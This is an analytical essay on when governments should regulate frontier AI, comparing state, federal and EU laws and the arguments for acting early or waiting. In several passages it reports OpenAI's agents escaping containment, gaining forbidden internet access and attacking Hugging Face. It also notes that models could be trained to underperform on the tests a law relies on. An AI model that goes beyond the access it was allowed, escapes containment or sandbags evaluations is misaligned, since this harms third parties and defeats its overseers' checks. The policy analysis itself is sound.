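These arguments support different laws. If a window is closing, legislators should start with whatever is becoming entrenched. If the aim is to prepare, governments need reports, testing and skilled staff. If the aim is to prevent permanent harm, they need the power to stop a dangerous model before its developer releases it.

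### A closing window

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the frontier AI bill SB 1047 and asked a group of experts how the state should approach AI instead. They wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely" and that early design choices can create lasting path dependence.

The main example is the internet. Its early protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976, researchers had documented 339 computer crimes from 1974 and were suggesting ways to improve security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread to 5–10 percent of computers on the internet within a day, and he couldn't stop it. The government prosecuted him, but the weaknesses remained as the internet became commercial. By 2002 service providers, copyright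 owners and ordinary users all had a stake in how the internet worked, and it was too late to secure its foundations.

Unlike the motorists in Collingridge's example, people knew about this problem while they could still fix it. But the network is an imperfect guide for California, because the Defense Department was building it and could have changed its design directly, while no state designs frontier AI models. The experts also point out that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its deployment. OpenAI's escaped agents have since made isolation look less reliable.

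New York legislators made the argument sound more urgent. In August 2025 the state senator Andrew Gounardes was promoting his frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, claimed that experts increasingly agreed that the "policy window" for dealing with severe risks might soon close. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), which announced the governor's signature, repeated the claim, and Gounardes's co-sponsor, Alex Bores, spoke of "this narrow window". Both statements quote the California experts, who had written only that the opportunity "may not remain open indefinitely". They also quote the *International AI Safety Report* on what AI systems might soon be able to do, which is not evidence about how long legislators have to act.

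Events since then give mixed evidence on whether the political window is closing. The California experts recommended more outside evaluation of AI models. California didn't make audits compulsory that year, but Illinois did in July 2026, so the window had not closed. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend its law, a month after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. This suggests that an alarming incident can also open a window.

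New York, by contrast, weakened its law before it took effect. The sponsors say technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to defeat or weaken the bill. If the industry's political spending grows with its revenue, strong rules could become harder to pass even while the technology remains easy to change. But a few bills in about a year are not enough evidence of a trend.

### Permanent harm

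The California experts warn of "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", though they note that specialists disagree about how likely these are. They argue that legislators don't have to wait for a harm to occur to act, just as nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be devastating. Careful modelling can also provide early evidence. In 1968 a study commissioned by the American oil industry predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could rise by 25 percent by 2000, and linked the rise to a warmer climate.

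California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. The risk must be one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But severe harm is not always permanent. The damage from a billion-dollar cyberattack may be repairable, whereas publishing the weights of a dangerous model is irreversible even if nobody has yet misused it. The legislature's reasons for the law, given in its opening findings, include hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but the findings don't mention irreversibility.

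The original RAISE Act fits the argument from permanent harm much better. The version that passed in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation and sought fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. SB 1047 had a similar ban and would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

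New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection is an example of the information problem, because to make the bill's ban specific, legislators would have had to say which risks are unreasonable and which tests reveal them, and researchers don't yet agree on that. The amendments of March 2026 replaced the whole text and dropped the ban. The legislature could have kept the ban and let a regulator work out the details, but it chose to make the law more like California's.

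### Preparation

SB 53 best illustrates the case for preparation. When the bill passed the state Senate in May 2025, it was mainly about protecting whistleblowers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). By September, after the experts had published their findings, the Assembly had added duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

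The findings in AGORA's online copy of *California SB 53* (2025) state that legislation should "track the frontier" and alert policymakers to serious risks. They also state that smaller companies' models may become dangerous in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". So California's legislators expected to be able to act again later, which is almost the opposite of the closing-window argument.

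The California experts use the tobacco industry to show why governments need their own information. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the companies emphasised doubt in public even though their own research confirmed the link. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was one mild sentence, and the companies didn't reach their main legal settlement with American states until 1998. The experts conclude that companies may know far more about a product than regulators do, and that independent people should check what companies disclose, though they don't accuse AI developers of similar deceit.

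*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest argument for preparing first. It starts from four premises: within ten years, AI might transform society as the industrial revolution did; nobody knows what such AI would be able to do or how best to govern it; governments will have to oversee it to some extent because of its military uses; and a capable regulator takes years to build. The paper concludes that governments should avoid strict rules for now but urgently prepare to make good ones. It argues that if they wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

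Suppose a new regulator needs three years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, and clear evidence of a danger arrives one year before the government has to act. If the government starts building the regulator when the evidence arrives, it will be two years late. If it starts today, the regulator will be ready in time for any danger that becomes clear at least two years from now.

Winter and Bullock want developers to report test results and security measures to the federal government, and independent auditors to check both whether a company follows its safety plan and whether the plan is good enough. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, better security against theft of model weights, and hiring rules that let regulators compete for experts. Some of this would take companies very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would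 have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

They think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on such preparation, even if a particular policy has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. How much is worth spending depends on the stakes. A 5 percent chance of preventing a $100 billion loss is worth $5 billion, which would fund a very good regulator but is far from unlimited. Justifying almost unlimited spending requires their premise that AI could matter at least as much as the industrial revolution.

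One objection is that a regulator with more power may look for reasons to use it, or that a government may use it against political opponents. To limit these risks, Winter and Bullock want elected officials to supervise regulators, and they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments can abuse them. Most of their recommendations give a government information rather than control over companies.

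But information has option value only if the government can still act on it. In the earlier worked example, people learned whether a technology was harmful after deploying it, but the knowledge was worthless because they couldn't withdraw the technology. Protecting weights from theft preserves some ability to act. But reports and expert staff don't stop algorithms from improving or businesses from becoming more dependent on AI, so a well-informed regulator could still be too late. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, and they think much stricter policies have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that preparation keeps the important options open.

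### What the laws require

The table below compares the main duties and penalties for large developers. It includes both versions of the RAISE Act.

| Law | Safety framework | Incident reports | Checks on the developer | Penalties and restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published and reviewed yearly | Within 15 days | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
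| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Published, with a fuller copy for officials on request | Within 72 hours | Developer keeps records that would let others repeat its tests | Fines of up to $30 million; ban on deploying a model with unreasonable risk |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Published and reviewed yearly | Within 72 hours | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Fines of up to $3 million; no operating without a current disclosure statement |
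| Illinois SB 315 | Published and updated yearly | Required | Yearly independent audit | Fines of up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Written, and in some cases sent to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Commission can evaluate a model itself | Fines; Commission can restrict or recall a model |

The American laws mainly supply information. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't limit how capable a model may be, set a minimum testing period or prevent a developer from publishing weights. They can still influence what companies do, because a developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make misleading claims about catastrophic risk. But the developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

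The fines are also small. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of revenue. New York's original maximum would have been 6 percent.

These laws were easy to adopt partly because they require things that leading developers already did. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, and in 2025 Gounardes argued that the RAISE Act was feasible because major developers had volunteered to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. This helps show that the rules were practical, but it weakens the claim that legislators had to act quickly. Requiring companies to publish a safety framework would probably be about as easy in 2028 as it was in 2025. A government that waited would lose three years of records and experience, a loss that the preparation argument takes into account.

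The Illinois law goes further by requiring audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move to independent verification. But the auditors check compliance, so a company could pass by keeping a weak promise. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, he didn't argue that time to steer AI was running out. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes him calling Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth".

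New York now requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, according to the amended text published by the New York State Senate. A company doesn't have to show that its model is safe. But the state will have a register of developers and an office, funded by those developers, that handles their reports. If legislators later wanted to make operating conditional on safety, they could build on that register and office.

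The EU's Act contains the strongest restrictions in the table and comes closest to responding to permanent harm. It covers reasonably foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened. Winter and Bullock report that its Code of Practice invokes a version of the precautionary principle that weighs the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating. The Commission's power to recall a model is useful for closed models, but the Commission can't retrieve copies of published weights.

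### When the duties start

Recently, each leading AI model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that pace, the best model will have changed many times between the adoption of most of these laws and the date their main duties or powers begin.

| Law | Adopted | Start of main duty or power | Wait | Changes of leading model at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 2 |
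| RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 8 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months | 11 |
| EU AI Act, Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | In force August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months | 15 |

The laws can still be useful despite these delays, since a duty that begins in 2027 will apply to the frontier models of 2027 and later. Companies also need time to comply. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to use the wait to combine their compliance programmes for the three states. The closing-window argument may require only that legislators pass a law while they still can.

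The delays matter more if serious harm could come soon. In September 2026, Amodei expressed fear about much more capable rogue agents in the following 6 to 12 months. Illinois will not require its first audits until after that period. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's safety framework requirement also starts in 2028, and its whistleblower rules start in 2027.

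New York may already have missed some information because of its delay. The original RAISE Act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, in March 2026, and it defined a safety incident more broadly than California does. Its definition included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Around 26 May, OpenAI's staff saw an agent getting forbidden internet access. Under the original law, the company would arguably have had to tell the state within 72 hours, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It might still not have reported the incident, given how badly it misjudged the early signs.

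### When the rules go out of date

Critics of early regulation object that it writes into law a view of the technology that soon goes out of date. The EU's AI Act is their best example. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, classified AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as sorting job applications, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators could correct this only because they were still negotiating the Act when foundation models came into wide use.

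The final Act may have a similar problem. It regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and Winter and Bullock say it is often unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own full set of duties. The Act can also miss capability gains that come without a new model. The Commission can adjust many of the details, but Winter and Bullock quote an assessment that the Act's "core definitional frameworks remain frozen".

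SB 1047 would have become outdated even faster. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. That figure leaves out earlier research, and the bill would still have covered expensive American models, but it would have missed models like R1. Earlier drafts let a regulator update the definition of a covered model. Legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure startups that the bill wouldn't apply to them, so its rigidity came from a political compromise as well as a poor forecast.

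Supporters of early laws reply that legislators can build in ways to adjust them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state's new office can make rules. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act. The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU AI Act without new legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

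California's yearly review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. That definition caused trouble in 2026 because, according to a state official, it didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. The legislature can still change it, but a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the attack. Changing a definition that the review does cover would take about as long, because the department can only recommend changes.

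New York adopted California's definition of an incident in March 2026, and Illinois did so on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for the rest of the country, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Matching laws make compliance easier for companies, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' rules as a de facto national standard. But unless Congress replaces those rules, all three states will probably have to act to fix the definition.

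Flexible rules let a regulator redefine which companies a law covers, but a regulator is less accountable to voters than a legislature, and a startup can't be sure that it will remain exempt. Winter and Bullock think the flexibility is worth some loss of accountability and certainty, provided that legislators limit the regulator's powers and supervise how it uses them. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. A legislature could pass a strict rule of this kind now without restricting today's models, but it would need a reliable test for that ability.

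## The same dilemma in the case for waiting

Opponents of early AI laws also start from the information problem. If nobody can foresee the harms of a young technology, legislators who act early will probably address the wrong ones. In The Regulatory Review, the governance professors Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write that when steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers.

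The power problem can apply to the law itself. Once a rule is in force, companies hire staff to comply with it, auditors earn money from it, and firms that have already paid for compliance have less reason to want it gone. Large firms may even benefit, because compliance takes a larger share of a small competitor's revenue. In a hypothetical example, compliance costs $5 million a year, which is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion but half of revenue for a startup with sales of $10 million. The benefits that a bad rule prevents are also hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients a delayed medical tool would have helped. Fraud, negligence and discrimination are already illegal, with or without AI, so courts and existing regulators can deal with many harms as they appear.

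According to this argument, waiting to legislate preserves option value, because a government can still pass a law next year but may be stuck with a bad one it passes now. This conclusion holds only if laws are harder to reverse than the spread of AI.

### How hard it is to undo an AI law

Recent AI laws have been fairly easy to change, at least before companies had to obey them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. New York rewrote its RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it.

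The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* dates the change to 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. The European Commission's main reason was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser add that the Trump administration had apparently pressed the EU hard to loosen its rules. The separate duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

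These cases are evidence against the fear that governments can't undo a bad law. But all three changes came before the main duties applied, and a law that companies have followed for ten years may be harder to remove. The changes also mostly loosened or delayed duties, and tightening a law may be harder than loosening it, although the EU did add a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between acting badly and waiting too long, because it assumes legislators get only one attempt. They want governments to adopt tentative rules and revise them as they learn. They consider inaction a decision too, since it shapes how society develops. They admit this is difficult in practice, because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more opportunities to weaken a rule, so a government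 would need its own evidence of what the rule had achieved.

### What people are waiting for

Some people want to wait for evidence of harm. Others want to wait until the technology is stable enough to write a law for it, and others would oppose most regulation at any time. Evidence of harm could persuade the first group, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that AI is still changing too fast or that governments usually make things worse.

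In 2023 the British government was waiting for more evidence before writing new AI laws. In its March white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it asked existing regulators to apply five general principles without a new law. It feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation and slow its own response to later advances. In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand. He also announced what is now the AI Security Institute to study the risks.

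In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, once people understood the risks better. It said it would consider binding rules if existing safeguards proved inadequate, voluntary measures and existing legal powers weren't enough, and it had found a targeted remedy. The Labour government elected that July promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

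Governor Newsom of California also wanted more evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models were just as dangerous. It would also have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, even outside risky settings. But Newsom wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, and he asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. His experts reported nine months later, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. This wait produced evidence and ended with a law, though the law had no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on deploying models with unreasonable risks.

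Michael Edesess, a mathematician and economist in Hong Kong, argued for waiting in *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it* (2026), written after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026. He approves of the restriction but doubts that officials could have written a rule requiring it, or enforced one in time. He wants an industry consortium to set standards first, because it could change them faster than a government could change a law. Government rules might follow as experience accumulates, perhaps at the consortium's request. His plan depends on developers recognising a danger and acting on it. Anthropic did so with Mythos, but OpenAI had about six weeks of warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

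### Waiting for the technology to settle

Leicht's *A Moving Target* (July 2025) argues that legislators keep writing rules for a version of AI that developers are about to leave behind. Its main example is the EU's AI Act, whose compute thresholds became a poorer fit soon after legislators added them.

Leicht considers two ways to tell which kind of AI will last. Governments could watch where computing power goes, but the same chips can serve many approaches, and companies may reveal a research breakthrough only once it is in a product. Governments could instead wait for measurable effects on jobs, growth or safety. But Leicht accepts that this signal might come too late, because a sudden advance could make AI dangerous before those effects appeared in any statistics.

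Leicht doubts that a conditional law, like the event-triggered rules that Winter and Bullock suggest, would solve the problem yet. If an expert panel decides when the condition is met, companies can't predict their duties. If a precise test decides, developers can train models to do badly on it to escape the law. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing until some unknown date.

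He concludes that people didn't know enough in 2025 to regulate AI comprehensively, but he supports narrower measures such as reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers and outside testing. These make sense for many kinds of AI and help governments find out which kind they face. However, he thinks they are too small to solve the main problem.

In 2025 Leicht expected AI to move towards agents that work for long periods, trained with a lot of reinforcement learning and run with a lot of computing power. That description still fits the frontier in December 2026, which is some evidence that the technology has become more predictable. But 17 months is a short time to judge by, and the quality of the tests needed for a conditional law is still a problem.

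In an earlier article, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argues that acting too soon is politically risky because a law against future harms imposes paperwork immediately, while any benefits come later. He adds that the law's supporters may lose credibility if they describe frightening scenarios that don't happen soon, and that opponents who organise to fight a bill stay organised afterwards. He thinks the first years after ChatGPT would have been better spent building expert public institutions. He concedes that his argument is weaker if AI could become very dangerous without causing smaller accidents first.

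### Cochrane and the forgone benefits

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published an open letter on AI's economic effects. They asked for more research and for new policies and institutions to help AI complement human workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, who thinks societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

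The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied on X, "You must be kidding." He objected that the letter called for policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", as quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The economics blogger Noah Smith, whom a friend had asked to sign, responded on Noahpinion with *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, a title taken from what he calls the politician's fallacy.

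Cochrane set out his reasons in a Cato Institute podcast. He thinks governments can respond to job losses if they occur, because earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed and American unemployment was only 4.1 percent. He wants anyone proposing a regulation to identify a market failure, explain how the regulation would fix it and consider how the regulators might fail. He also argues that governments can do great harm by acting on vague fears, citing nuclear power, which he thinks would have reduced climate change, and genetically modified crops, whose benefits Europe went without for a generation. He particularly fears a system in which officials approve models before release, because they could use it to censor what chatbots tell people about politics.

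Waiting is more reasonable for job losses than for many other harms. Governments publish employment figures every month, and they can support or retrain workers after losses begin. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. A government could watch this trend for a while and still be able to respond, though some young people would miss the start of a career.

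Cochrane's comparison with early aircraft, whose dangers people fixed as they appeared, works less well for harms that spread. A crash destroyed one plane, and engineers could study the wreck before building the next, but nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model. His own test may also support some regulation. A company that tests hacking agents gets most of the benefit, while other companies bear much of the damage if the agents escape. Economists call this an externality, a standard kind of market failure. OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face on the day the letter appeared, but neither Cochrane nor the public knew this when he posted his reply.

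There is little good data on the size of the forgone benefits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the trade group assumes rather than observes. The forgone benefits also depend on the rule, because a long approval process could delay every new model, while a duty to report accidents wouldn't delay any.

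### Waiting for evidence that nobody has to produce

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that governments need evidence, but argue that demanding too much evidence before passing any regulation can delay the rules that would produce it. Without access to models or a duty to report accidents, outsiders can't easily show that a harm exists. A company can then point to the lack of evidence as a reason not to require disclosure.

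They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before, and companies choose much of what the public learns about their models. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to neglect unfamiliar and diffuse harms, even serious ones.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose 15 goals for regulation meant first to gather evidence. These include model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. This is a convincing reply to people who are waiting for evidence, but someone can accept it and still think it is too early for comprehensive rules. Leicht, for example, holds that view and supports similar measures.

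Legislators can also write evidence-gathering rules badly, as California apparently did with its definition of a critical incident. But waiting wouldn't have given the state a report on the attack on Hugging Face either, and legislators learned from the mistake what their definition had missed.

### Whether 2026 ended the wait

An argument for waiting is easier to judge if its supporters say what would persuade them to act. Most of them do so only vaguely.

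| Who wanted to wait | What would end the wait | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British government, 2024 | Existing safeguards, voluntary measures and legal powers are inadequate, and a targeted remedy exists | Safeguards failed at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the government has not introduced a frontier AI bill |
| Newsom, 2024 | An empirical analysis of where AI is heading | His experts supplied one in 2025, and he signed SB 53 |
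| Leicht, 2025 | Reliable signs of a lasting technology, or a workable conditional law | Agents remain the main direction, but tests are still unreliable |
| Edesess, 2026 | More experience with industry standards, perhaps followed by a request from industry | OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, though not through a consortium |
| Cochrane, 2026 | A market failure that regulation could fix | One company's test harmed another company, but mass unemployment has not appeared |

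The 2026 incidents come closest to meeting these conditions in the case of rules on containing agents and reporting their escapes, because the harm is real and its causes are fairly well understood. They provide much less support for comprehensive regulation, since they don't show which kinds of AI will last or which limits would work.

Ben Lorica, a technology writer, draws roughly this line in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). He describes himself as cautious about new regulation and normally prefers to apply existing laws to AI in each industry, but he now supports security requirements for training and a duty to report serious incidents involving internal models. He doubts, however, that a ban on recursive self-improvement would be enforceable without a clear definition. For example, it would be unclear whether the ban covered a programming agent that improves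 part of a company's training software.

Existing law has had some effect. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in June without needing a new statute, and an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating several AI developers. But export controls were a crude tool for a problem with a model's safeguards, and an investigation that follows an attack can't prevent it. Existing law is most useful when a harm has an identifiable victim and courts can award that person compensation.

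### Stopping the states

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block most state regulation of AI for ten years. Their proposal had a fixed end date and no provision for ending early, so states would have had to wait even if clear evidence of harm appeared. At the recent pace, the leading model would have changed about 74 times in that time. Although Leicht thought it was too early for comprehensive rules, he opposed the moratorium because governments might suddenly need to act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

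President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that politicians from both parties objected. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order couldn't block states. The federal steps that followed weren't statutes either. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the FTC proposed a policy that would treat some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal rules.

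Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, has much the same effect as a moratorium if Congress puts little in place of the state laws. If Congress passes strong rules of its own, companies get one standard and the public is still protected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a compromise from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. At a December debate, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

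Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to be transparent, undergo independent audits and report incidents. It would also prevent states from adding new duties in those areas. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI helps to build new models with little human involvement.

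### Washington after the election

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Twenty days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord resembles the industry standards that Edesess wanted and could provide useful experience. But the public most needs the companies to keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive, and a company can still leave the accord at that point.

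The November elections made federal legislation more likely. Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that the party won both chambers and that Trump vowed to veto the bills it passes. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democrats among the 100 senators and at least 259 among the 435 representatives. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so it would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

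Some Republicans already want strict rules. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed requiring developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their frontier models before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that his bill could let the government nationalise a successful model, which would discourage people from building one. Another Hawley bill would ban AI companions for minors. It had 12 co-sponsors from both parties in April, and Reason considered it the current AI bill most likely to become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also finds bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

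Even the Cato Institute, which opposes most regulation, is now discussing what a federal law should contain. In October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026) argued for one national statute that overrides state laws. After the elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) suggested that the threat of a veto could produce light regulation that deals with the main concerns. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) also argues that Congress should lead, but calls for decisive action now because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

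Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, doubts that Congress can yet override a veto of strong rules. He suggests that it question company staff under oath at hearings and add smaller measures, such as more money for the government's AI testing centre, to bills that the president can't easily reject. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic researcher's resignation did the most to build support in Congress, and he expects that stronger laws will need another shock at least as large. In the days after such a shock, angry legislators who know less about AI may want to act at once, so he wants people to draft good legislation now, while they still have time to think.
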